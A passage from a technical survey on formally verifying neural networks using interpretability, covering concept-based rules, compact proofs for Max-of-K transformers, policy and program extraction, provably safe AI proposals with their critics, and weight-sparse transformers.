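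No expert could review a pattern over hundreds of neurons in an image classifier in the same way, which is the best argument for using concepts. Anyone can agree that a truck should have wheels rather than wings, and Mangal and colleagues took their properties from human annotations of the images, not from ResNet18. The rule about right bends also came from people who know how to drive. The circularity objection therefore doesn't apply to the wording of these rules. But the reviewer approves only the word "wheels", and the verifier checks a direction in a 512-dimensional space that is meant to represent it.

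### When the concept detector is wrong

The harm a wrong detector does depends on where it appears in the rule. In "if the road bends right, don't steer far left", the detector is in the condition. A false alarm only gives the verifier more cases to prove, but a missed bend is worse because the proof omits that case without anyone noticing. In "if the answer is truck, wheels score higher than wings", the detector is in the conclusion, so reporting wheels too readily is dangerous because it makes the rule easier to prove.

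Cheng and colleagues deal with missed cases by weakening the claim. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characterizer misses it, they offer a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaved safely on the bends missed in training. This can sound stronger than it is, because γ is a share of all images, not of right bends. If 5% of images show right bends and the characterizer misses a fifth of them, γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, but the proof doesn't cover a fifth of all right bends. The monitor may not flag those bends either, since they can produce ordinary activations.

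The detector's errors are also correlated with the network's. Mangal and colleagues show a picture of a plane that ResNet18 labels as a ship. CLIP labels the picture as a plane when given it directly, but as a ship when given ResNet18's vector through the linear map. A check that ResNet18 based its label on ship-like concepts could therefore pass on this plane, because the concept scores come from the same faulty encoding as the label. Cheng and colleagues' characterizer has the same weakness, since its only input is the output of the network's earlier layers.

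Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, doubt that CLIP can separate visually similar concepts such as a circle and an octagon, which matters for a rule like "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They instead train linear detectors on the network's own hidden layers, then search for images that break the rule. To do this, they score how well an image satisfies the rule, from 0 to 1. One possible score is 1 − a(1 − s), where a is the detectors' confidence that a sign is red and octagonal, and s is the network's confidence that it is a stop sign. An ordinary gradient attack can then change the image to lower the score. They report that retraining on the resulting images preserves the robustness gains of ordinary adversarial training and is better at removing a network's reliance on misleading cues.

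For the rule "no octagon, no stop sign", the attack can produce an image that the network still labels a stop sign although the octagon detector no longer fires. Either the network is relying on something other than shape, or the attack has fooled the detector. Running the network again confirms both outputs but doesn't show which explanation is right, so somebody has to look at the image. An attack on the label alone is easier to interpret, because a small change that flips the label of a clear stop sign is a failure regardless of the detectors' outputs.

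Simulation removes the need for a detector to identify the conditions in a scene, because a program sets them. In *SafeDNN*, Pasareanu describes a project that tested a car detector on images from a video game, where the weather, the time of day and the position of every car were known. In a scene where the sun rises ahead of the camera, the car detector failed on 38.3% of images. It failed on 83.4% of those that matched a rule combining neutral weather, an hour no later than 8, a car's heading and another car's colour. A person can recognise glare as a plausible cause. But the rule is a statistic about simulated scenes, not a proof, and real photographs don't come with these settings recorded.

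### Using the patterns inside a proof

Activation patterns are much safer to use when the specification comes from elsewhere. Gopinath and colleagues took three properties of ACAS Xu, each of which requires the advice B, "clear of conflict", throughout some region A of distances, angles and speeds. They looked for a pattern P in the fifth layer and had Reluplex prove that A guarantees P and that P guarantees B, instead of proving directly that A guarantees B. The pattern is only a hint here, because one of the two proofs would have failed if P had been a bad choice.

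For the first property, this took 7 minutes, compared with 31 for a direct proof. A direct proof of the second property had timed out after 12 hours. No single pattern covered that property's whole region, so the researchers split the proof into two batches of smaller checks and ran them in parallel. The first batch finished in an hour, and the longest job in the second took 2 hours 10 minutes. The third property takes about 5 hours to prove directly. Its first batch took 6 minutes and its second took at most an hour and a half. The comparisons for the second and third properties favor the method because they set many parallel jobs against a single run of Reluplex. A fairer test would also divide the region for the direct proof and use the same number of machines.

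## Shorter proofs from knowledge of the algorithm

Gopinath and colleagues used a pattern in the activations to break one proof into two easier ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of how a network works to plan whole proofs. Each proof gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all the inputs it can receive, so it covers far more than a small box around one input. Running the network on every input would give the exact accuracy, but they wanted to know whether understanding the network's algorithm would let them prove a bound close to that accuracy with much less computation.

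### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They call the task Max-of-K, where K is the length of the list. With K = 4 there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible lists, few enough to try them all, and the average accuracy was 0.9992. Training used less than 2.5% of the lists.

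These transformers have a single attention head and no ReLU neurons. Attention is a weighted average. The network gives each number in the list an attention score s, which depends on that number, its position and the last number in the list. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of number i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + e^(s_3) + e^(s_4)).

Each number also has a set of 64 output scores, one for each possible answer. The network averages the four sets using the attention weights, adds a set of smaller scores that depend only on the last number (the direct path), and outputs the answer with the highest total.

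Because the network has no ReLU neurons, we can multiply out the weight matrices and write the whole network as five tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries: the attention each number gets for each possible last number, the output scores each number contributes, and the scores the direct path adds. The other two are much smaller and hold the effects of position.

Gross and colleagues worked out from these tables that the network attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. They analyzed attention with a singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of simpler ones. Each simpler table has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, and its singular value measures its size. In the attention table, the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so one column times one row reproduces the table almost exactly.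 The column is nearly constant, so the last number in the list hardly affects which numbers get attention. The row rises steadily, and adding 1 to a number raises its attention score by 1.236 on average, which multiplies its weight by e^1.236, or about 3.4.

In the list 12, 40, 37, 22, for example, 40 gets about 98% of the attention. If we replace 37 with 39, 40's share drops to about 77%. The hard lists are therefore those whose two largest numbers are close together.

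The evidence for copying is that each number above about 6 contributes more to its own output score than to any other number's. Only about one list in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7. Position does not seem to matter, because average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993 when the researchers set its effect on attention to zero.

### What the proofs establish

Let f(t) be 1 if the network answers list t correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Each theorem has the form

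average of f(t) over all lists t ≥ b,

where b is a number computed from the network's weights. A proof has two parts. One is a computation, C, that takes the weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network with this architecture, the number C returns is never higher than the accuracy. Running C on a particular network then gives b. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the arithmetic needed to run C, since the argument itself is short by comparison.

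The explanation only helps a researcher choose C here. The argument about C has to work for all networks, including those that use some other algorithm. If we ran C on a network that paid most attention to small numbers, it would return a bound near zero, which is true but too low to be useful. The conclusion does depend on the argument about C, and the researchers only sketch parts of it. They also leave for later work the difference between the real numbers in their argument and the rounded ones in a computer.

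To be valid for every network, C must allow for the worst possible effect of whatever the explanation leaves out. Setting the position effects to zero was an ablation, the usual test of faithfulness, but it measured the accuracy of an altered network, and the theorem is about the original one. A proof can ignore position only after allowing for the most harm it could do. If the right answer leads by 7 without the position effects, and they can change the lead by at most 0.5, then the lead is at least 6.5 with them. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal, or worst-case, ablation. C subtracts the same amount for every list, even if the worst case never occurs.

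### From brute force to a cubic proof

The longest proof runs the network on every list. It takes about 2^47 operations, and its bound of 0.9992 is exact.

The next proof relies on a property of weighted averages. Take a list whose largest number is 40, whose last number is 22, and whose other two numbers are x and y. Pick any wrong answer. Let v_x be the amount by which x's output scores favour the wrong answer over 40, and let w_x be e raised to x's attention score. Leaving out position and the direct path, the wrong answer's lead over 40 is

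L(x, y) = (N + w_x·v_x + w_y·v_y) / (D + w_x + w_y),

where N and D collect the terms for 40 and 22. Now compare this with L(x, x) and L(y, y), the leads when the list contains x twice or y twice. The numerator of L(x, y) is the average of their numerators, and its denominator is the average of their denominators. All the denominators are positive, so L(x, y) must lie between L(x, x) and L(y, y). If the wrong answer trails when x appears twice and when y appears twice, it also trails when the list has one of each.

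C therefore has to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Suppose 35 of the 40 numbers below 40 pass the check when they appear twice. The two free places can then hold any of 35² pairs, and 40 can be in any of the first three positions, so 40 checks certify 3 × 35² = 3,675 of the 4,800 lists of this type. The remaining 1,125 count as errors, although the network may answer many of them correctly. This is one reason the bound is lower than the true accuracy.

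Roughly 180,000 checks replace 16.8 million runs of the network. Each check is also quick, because C computes the five tables once and then looks up what it needs. The proof takes about 2^25 operations and gives an average bound of 0.953. The saving may be smaller than the brute-force count of 2^47 operations suggests, because that count implies about 8 million operations per list, which seems high for a network with about 8,300 parameters.

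Little of this saving depends on what the network has learned, because the argument about averages applies to any network with this architecture. We know from the explanation that position has little effect, so assuming the worst about it weakens the result only slightly.

### Removing one more loop

The work in the last proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size because C loops over the largest number, the last number and one other number. Avoiding the third loop requires knowing more about the algorithm.

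In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, attending to the largest number typically puts the right answer ahead by at least 7. Attending to another number can favour a wrong answer by about 43, which would be enough to reverse the result. But a number one less than the largest gets only about 0.3 times as much attention, which reduces its effect to about 13. The effect falls to about 1.1 for a number three less than the largest, and to about 0.3 for a number four less. Once a number is a few below the largest, it hardly matters which number it is, so C can treat all such numbers as a group and assume that each has the worst output scores of any in the group.

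The gap required varies from case to case, so the researchers supply C with a table of gaps, mostly between 1 and 5. Lists with a number inside the gap count as errors, and these make up about 6.9% of lists. The length of the proof includes the computation needed to check this table but not to find it. The most obvious way of finding the table takes longer than the brute-force proof, so for now a short proof doesn't mean that the whole project took less computation, though the researchers expect the search would be very easy to speed up.

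Dropping a loop can also loosen the bound. Suppose C must compute the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where x might be the largest number, z the last number, and y an answer whose score depends on both. Trying every combination of x, y and z takes cubic time. Minimising f and g separately takes quadratic time and gives a valid lower bound, but the two minima may use different values of y.

The mean-plus-difference step repairs most of the damage. Let m(y) be the average of g(y, z) over all z. Adding and subtracting m(y) gives

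f(x, y) + g(y, z) = [f(x, y) + m(y)] + [g(y, z) − m(y)],

so the sum is never less than the minimum of the first bracket plus the minimum of the second. Each bracket involves only two variables, which keeps the cost quadratic.

For example, let f be 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. Let g be −9.5 or −8.5 when y = 0, depending on z, and 0.5 or 1.5 when y = 1. The true minimum of f + g is 0.5. Minimising f and g separately gives a bound of 0 − 9.5 = −9.5, because it combines f at y = 1 with g at y = 0. With the extra step, m is −9 when y = 0 and 1 when y = 1. Then f + m is always 1 and g − m is never below −0.5, so the bound is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the true minimum.

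This works well when g depends mostly on y and only slightly on z, and the error is at most twice the largest difference between g and its average. The direct path in these networks behaves roughly like this, since it mainly adds the same bias towards larger answers whatever the last number is. If the last number mattered more, the bound would still be valid but looser, and possibly worse than with separate minimisation. Here the step doubles the bound, from 0.349 to 0.702, with almost no extra computation.

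| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.999 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean-plus-difference | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic with a rank-one attention table | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| The same, with a cheaper error bound | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |

The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times less computation than the cubic proof, but its bound is about a quarter lower. That is a poor trade for a network this small, because a computer can do 2^25 operations very quickly. The saving grows with the vocabulary, though. For lists of ten numbers, the sub-cubic proof is 32 times shorter with 64 possible numbers and 128 times shorter with 128.

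### Longer lists, and a comparison with sampling

The cubic proof is more impressive on lists too long for brute force. For lists of twenty numbers, running the model on every input would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and gives an average bound of 0.884, compared with 0.941 for lists of five numbers and 0.914 for lists of ten.

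Random sampling is the obvious alternative when the goal is only to know the average accuracy. Ten thousand random lists are enough to estimate it to within 1.7 percentage points with 99% confidence. For lists of twenty numbers, the researchers' sampling estimate is 0.995, which is much higher than the accuracy the proof guarantees, though it is not certain.

Unlike sampling, the proof identifies particular groups of lists on which the network is always right. It can therefore bound the accuracy for any other mix of inputs, including one chosen by an attacker. An attacker who sent only uncertified lists would reduce that bound to zero, but could never cause an error on a certified list. Gross and colleagues compare their proofs with brute force and with one another, but they don't test whether an automatic verifier with branch and bound could do as well on the same networks.

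### Does a better explanation give a better bound?

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much of the network each proof treats as a black box. It counts the values that C has to look up because the explanation doesn't predict them. Brute force needs 64 output scores for each of 64^4 lists, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof needs only the entries of the five tables, about 12,800 values, or roughly 2^14.

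Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and found that the shorter ones generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. They take this as evidence that writing a compact proof requires understanding the model. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because looking up values takes computation, and a proof that looks up fewer of them will tend to be shorter anyway.

Across all the strategies, those that used more understanding had looser bounds, since a shorter description of a network usually leaves more out. But among proofs of the same type, and so of similar length, a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound. The researchers showed this for proofs that replace the attention table with a rank-one approximation, measuring faithfulness by the ratio of the first singular value to the second, which averages about 620. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, differences in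 this ratio account for 41% of the variation in the bound across the 151 networks (R² = 0.41). For longer lists and a larger vocabulary, the figure ranges from 22% to 42%.

The effect is modest: on the fitted line, a ratio one standard deviation higher goes with a bound about 2.6 percentage points higher, as a share of the network's true accuracy. Some relationship was to be expected, because a larger second singular value directly increases the error that C has to allow for. Still, the result supports using the tightness of a bound to grade explanations, at least when the proofs are of the same type.

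### Why small errors can make a bound useless

The attention table is the product of four matrices, and multiplying them out accounts for some of the proof's remaining computation. A shorter proof would use a low-rank approximation and bound the error without computing the full product.

In the closely examined network, after the researchers removed the largest components of the matrices, what remained could change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Adding 1 to a number raises its score by about 7, so the true error is small enough that it rarely affects which number gets the most attention. But calculating this limit requires the multiplication that the proof was supposed to avoid.

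Methods that need less computation give much larger error bounds. One multiplies the largest singular values of the four leftover matrices, which gives an error of up to 43, equivalent to a difference of about six between numbers in the list. Another, which needs even less computation, uses each matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and gives 2,732. This is equivalent to a difference of about 390, but the numbers only go from 0 to 63. The second bound therefore proves nothing, because it allows any number in the list to get more attention than the largest.

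The leftover matrices look like random noise, and the mismatch arises because noise mostly cancels. Suppose four matrices of the same shapes contained only +1s and −1s, chosen at random. Each entry of their product would be a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each +1 or −1. Most of the terms would cancel, and the typical size of the sum would be √32,768, or about 181. If C uses only the sizes of the entries, its bound has to allow for all the signs agreeing, which gives 32,768. Each extra matrix widens the gap. Gross and colleagues call errors that build up this way compounding structureless errors, and consider them a key obstacle to proofs of this kind.

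Their partial remedy for the attention table uses the largest difference within each row of a matrix. If C multiplies some of the matrices, this limits the error to 5.67, which is less than one step, and the average accuracy bound for this type of proof is 0.675. If C multiplies none of them, the limit is 97, or about 14 steps, and the average bound falls to 0.316. The bound falls partly because the largest number leads all the others by 14 or more in only 39% of lists.

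The researchers found no such remedy for the table of output scores, so all their proofs still multiply it out. They also doubt that a remedy always exists, since in many networks there may be no shorter way to show that the noise cancels than to carry out the multiplication. An alternative is to give up the guarantee and estimate the typical effect of the noise, an approach now studied in its own line of research.

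### Later compact proofs

Unlike most networks, Max-of-K networks have no ReLU neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a layer of ReLU neurons in a network trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. The method replaces a sum over neurons with an integral.

A simplified case shows how this shortens a proof. In a layer of 100 neurons with preferred angles a_i spaced evenly around a circle, neuron i computes ReLU(cos(θ − a_i)), where θ depends on the input. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by the spacing 2π/100, approximates the area under the positive part of a cosine wave over one full turn, which is 2 for every θ. The wave's slope is never steeper than 1, so a standard estimate limits the error to at most π²/100, or about 0.1. This bound holds for all inputs, and we can derive it without running the layer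 on any of them. The method requires neurons that line up along a curve in this way, with weights that match their spacing.

Another extension concerns group operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a deck of cards into a single shuffle. The two contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe were of a network trained on this task. Researchers can compare such explanations by building a compact proof of the same length from each and seeing which gives the better bound. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found a more detailed explanation of group operations gave a tighter bound at the same length. A weak bound might still reflect a clumsy proof rather than a bad explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi view compact proofs favourably, but their view isn't entirely independent, since Jaburi wrote the final version of the cubic proof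 for Gross and colleagues.

All these networks learned small mathematical tasks, and researchers had to devise the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes an automated method that could, in principle, turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it was trained on. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The paper tests the method on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model that writes simple stories.

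The proof goes through the model one layer at a time. Let e_n be a bound on the difference between the true activations at layer n and the crosscoder's reconstruction. If the layer can stretch differences by a factor of at most K, then

e_n ≤ K·e_(n−1) + d_n,

where d_n is the new error that appears when the layer acts on the reconstruction. The stretching makes errors compound here as well. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the bound after ten layers is about 102.

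Part of d_n comes from features that interact. The proof is simple if a single feature determines what each neuron does on a given input, but in an ordinary crosscoder the strongest feature supplies on average only 30% of a neuron's total input. Adding a penalty for interactions during training raises this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. A stronger penalty raises it to 92% but increases the reconstruction error by 25%.

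The bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the full model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* attributes this to error terms that are too large in current crosscoders. The reconstruction is also much less faithful in late layers. On a scale where 1 means that the model predicts text as well as before and 0 means that it does no better than with the layer's neurons switched off, the score falls from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. No compact proof seems to have yet given a useful bound on the accuracy of a whole network trained on anything but a toy task. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the narrower aim of proving statements about a transformer's attention for all inputs close to a given one.

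## Extracting a simpler program and verifying that instead

A compact proof has to account for every weight in the network, including the ones that look like noise. Another approach is to turn what the network has learned into something simpler, such as a decision tree, an automaton or ordinary code, and verify that instead of the network.

The value of such a proof depends on whether people then use the extracted program or the original network. If the program replaces the network, the proof applies to the system in use, even if the program is an imperfect copy. If the network stays in use, the proof establishes nothing about it until someone shows that the two agree wherever the property applies. For example, if they agree on 99.9% of inputs and the program provably never does anything dangerous, the network could still do something dangerous on the other 0.1%.

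### Decision trees that replace the network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracted decision trees from neural network policies, which had learned by trial and error to pick an action given the state of a simple game. A decision tree picks its action through a series of tests, such as "is the ball's height below 5?". Each series of answers ends in a leaf that names an action, and the states that reach a given leaf form a box. To find the distance from a state to the nearest state where the tree would act differently, a verifier measures the distance to each box with a different action and takes the smallest. It doesn't have to search through combinations of active and inactive neurons.

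The VIPER method lets the current decision tree play, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to all the data collected so far. It gives more weight to states where a bad move does more harm. In the video game Pong, for example, almost any move works when the ball is far away, so the tree doesn't need to copy the network in those states.

This weighting matters because agreement with the network can be a poor predictor of performance. Bastani and colleagues construct a game in which a policy that differs from the best one in a single state earns no reward, while another that differs in almost every state earns nearly the maximum.

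For Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves) that achieved a perfect score. The same approach without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. Computing the tree's robustness took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of these states and timed out after an hour on the fifth, but it was analysing a separately trained network rather than the tree's teacher. The tree receives a few numbers describing the ball and the paddle, while its teacher played from images, so the proof doesn't cover the step that gets those numbers from the screen.

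A robust player can still lose. Bastani and colleagues had no exact model of Atari Pong, so they wrote a toy version in which the ball bounces off three walls and a paddle at the bottom. A player never loses this game if a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies again. They used Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to check this claim.

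The 31-node tree for this game had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a starting position from which it loses. When the ball begins near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it. Either adding one condition to the tree or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 fixed this. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The original network didn't lose from that starting position, though Bastani and colleagues note that it might lose from others. Neither the tree's failure nor the later proof applies to the network, but this doesn't matter if the tree plays in the network's place.

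This quickly gets harder on the other tasks. A tree with a single test was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, but the safety proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, and the researchers report no verification of it.

VIPER is interpretability only in a loose sense, because it uses the network's choices and its estimates of future reward without using any information about how the network computes them. The tree doesn't have to be understandable either. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can trace the rules behind any one decision of a VIPER tree but can't follow a deep tree as a whole.

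### Automata that describe the network

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) kept the network and extracted a finite automaton to describe it. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each. The networks they studied accept or reject strings, and a finite automaton does the same job with a fixed set of states. To enforce the rule "never three 0s in a row", for example, an automaton needs four states: the string does not end in 0, it ends in exactly one 0, it ends in exactly two, or it has already broken the rule.

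They used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular string is accepted, and running the network answers it. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the answer must include a string on which it fails. For example, if L* proposed an automaton that accepts every string, the answer could be 000, which the network should reject.

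Answering an equivalence query exactly is probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it. They divide the possible hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state, which gives a second, cruder automaton. When the two automata disagree about a string, the network's output for that string shows which one is wrong. If it is the L* automaton, they give the string to L* as a counterexample. If it is the cruder one, they split one of its regions.

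Every counterexample is therefore genuine. But when the two automata agree, both could still differ from the network. The procedure recovered exactly the intended language in 36 of 54 experiments on networks trained to imitate random automata. In one of the other experiments, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

The method is more convincing as a way to find bugs. One network trained to recognise balanced parentheses made no mistakes on its roughly 44,600 training strings. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton, until the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random sampling didn't find any such string.

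Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with perfect accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the search found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extraction failed, however. After about three minutes L* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, so a proof about it would have been worthless for verifying the network.

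### Python code from small networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, an automated method for recovering the programs that recurrent networks have learned. MIPS trains the smallest network it can find that performs a task perfectly, simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour, and looks for whole numbers or bits encoded in the hidden states. If a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, for instance, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the value is 1.5k + 0.2 with k equal to 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS can then replace the value with k and search for a short formula that updates k.

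In the network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits. The recovered program uses the addition method that people learn at school. At each step, it takes the next digit of each number and the carry, outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where solving a task means producing Python code that is always right in testing. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task and saw only one pair of ten-number lists per attempt, while each network had trained on a very large number of examples. Michaud and colleagues had also discarded every task that the networks couldn't learn perfectly.

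The networks were small, with hidden states of 1 to 81 numbers, but MIPS still failed on tasks as simple as reporting the largest number so far. In some networks, noise caused a few wrong entries in a table of hidden states, which prevented MIPS from finding the formula. Others used continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent. Some of the correct programs are also rather odd. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each new number, and outputs 884 minus the result.

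Michaud and colleagues then translated the binary adder into Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, and proved that it gives the right answer for every pair of ten-bit numbers. The proof compares the program with ordinary addition, not with the network. That is enough if the program replaces the network, as they intend. In that case the extraction doesn't have to be reliable, because the proof would have failed if MIPS had recovered a faulty adder.

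Extracting an addition program from a network gains little, because anyone who can specify addition can also write an adder. Extraction is worth the trouble when a network has found a previously unknown algorithm for a task whose correct results people can specify. Michaud and colleagues hope for such discoveries, but their benchmark couldn't show one because they wrote the tasks themselves and favoured tasks with known algorithms.

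### The proposal to do this for powerful systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose applying this plan to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expect that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. Instead, AI would discover the algorithms, and people would deploy them as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. A simple program can check the proof, and specially designed hardware would run only proof-carrying code.

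Tegmark and Omohundro attribute the power of neural networks to how they learn. Training uses gradients to improve all the weights a little at a time, while a search through possible programs has no such guidance. Once trained, a network is only one of many ways to run the algorithm it has found, so they expect no loss of performance from replacing it with conventional software.

Extracting a program to verify assumes that the algorithm has a simpler form than the weights. A program that just lists the network's weights and multiplies them is no easier to verify than the network. Extraction helps if the code divides into parts that a prover can handle separately. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that if searching for a proof of length n takes 2^n steps, finding two proofs of length 20 takes about 2 million steps in total, while finding one of length 40 takes about a trillion. They expect AI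 programs to divide up in this way because human programs do.

They also argue that safety requires proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This is right in principle, but some true properties probably have no short proof, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

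### Objections

Critics have mostly attacked the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write it with AI assistance, starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and leaving "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) replies that formal proofs need fully specified rules, which we rarely have for the real world and certainly don't have for chemistry and biology. It takes examples of threats from Tegmark and Omohundro's paper and urges extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against them in the near term.

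The objection predates the proposal. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) argued that validating the specification of an agent in the physical world would require a complete physical model of that world. Much simpler systems have the same problem with conditions such as "contains a pedestrian". The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists properties of this kind among those that formal verification often can't handle.

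*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives the best answer to this. It makes the model of the world an explicit part of the guarantee, alongside the specification and the verifier. The model doesn't have to be complete, but it should include every effect relevant to the specification and be conservative where feasible. This seems workable for a lock or a drone in a fenced area. But the proof then takes the model as a premise, so a proof checker will accept it even if the model omits the way a system causes harm. In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one defender of formal methods agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but thought that more powerful adversaries and more mathematically capable AI would change the situation.

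*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents a more abstract obstacle. It calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. No system can be all three. The proofs draw on Turing's work on programs that never halt. For example, a program could ask the system whether the program itself will ever halt, and halt only if the system answers "no". Either answer would be false, so a safe system can't give one. The program then runs forever. A person who trusts the system can work this out, but the system can't say so. Because this definition of AGI requires a system to match or exceed people on every problem, the result doesn't rule out a verified system that is extremely useful but falls short on some problems.

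It is also unclear whether broad competence can be compressed into manageable code. The successful extractions involve games with a few variables, small formal languages and tasks that a programmer could finish in an afternoon. They give little reason to think that a language model's abilities could be extracted as a program with provable parts. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that we can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as networks become more intelligent. If so, more powerful systems might be easier to control.

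The progress he reports is instead in what he calls vericoding, in which a network writes new code together with a proof that the code is correct. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark and Omohundro had named two routes to their goal, having a network write the code directly and extracting it through interpretability. Vericoding doesn't require anybody to understand the network that writes the code, so its success strengthens the case for verified software but doesn't show that interpretability helps to produce it.

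### Training networks that are easier to take apart

Researchers can train a network that is less tangled from the start, instead of extracting a simple program from a tangled one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

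They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. To remove a component, they fixed it at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the output of another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing mark.

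Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which suggests that a long list could fool the circuit. Gao and colleagues confirmed by running the full model that it fails to close long nested lists properly, and found that dense models of similar ability also fail.

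These circuits are a less secure basis for a proof. Gao and colleagues tested them only on inputs from each task, using ablation, which they call an imperfect measure of faithfulness. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some attention channels and neurons left out of the description add another 1,217, so the circuit is far from a separate module that could be verified in isolation.

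A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have an interpretable role, far more than in dense models.

In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The researchers also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", in which case sparse training wouldn't yield a short program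 either.

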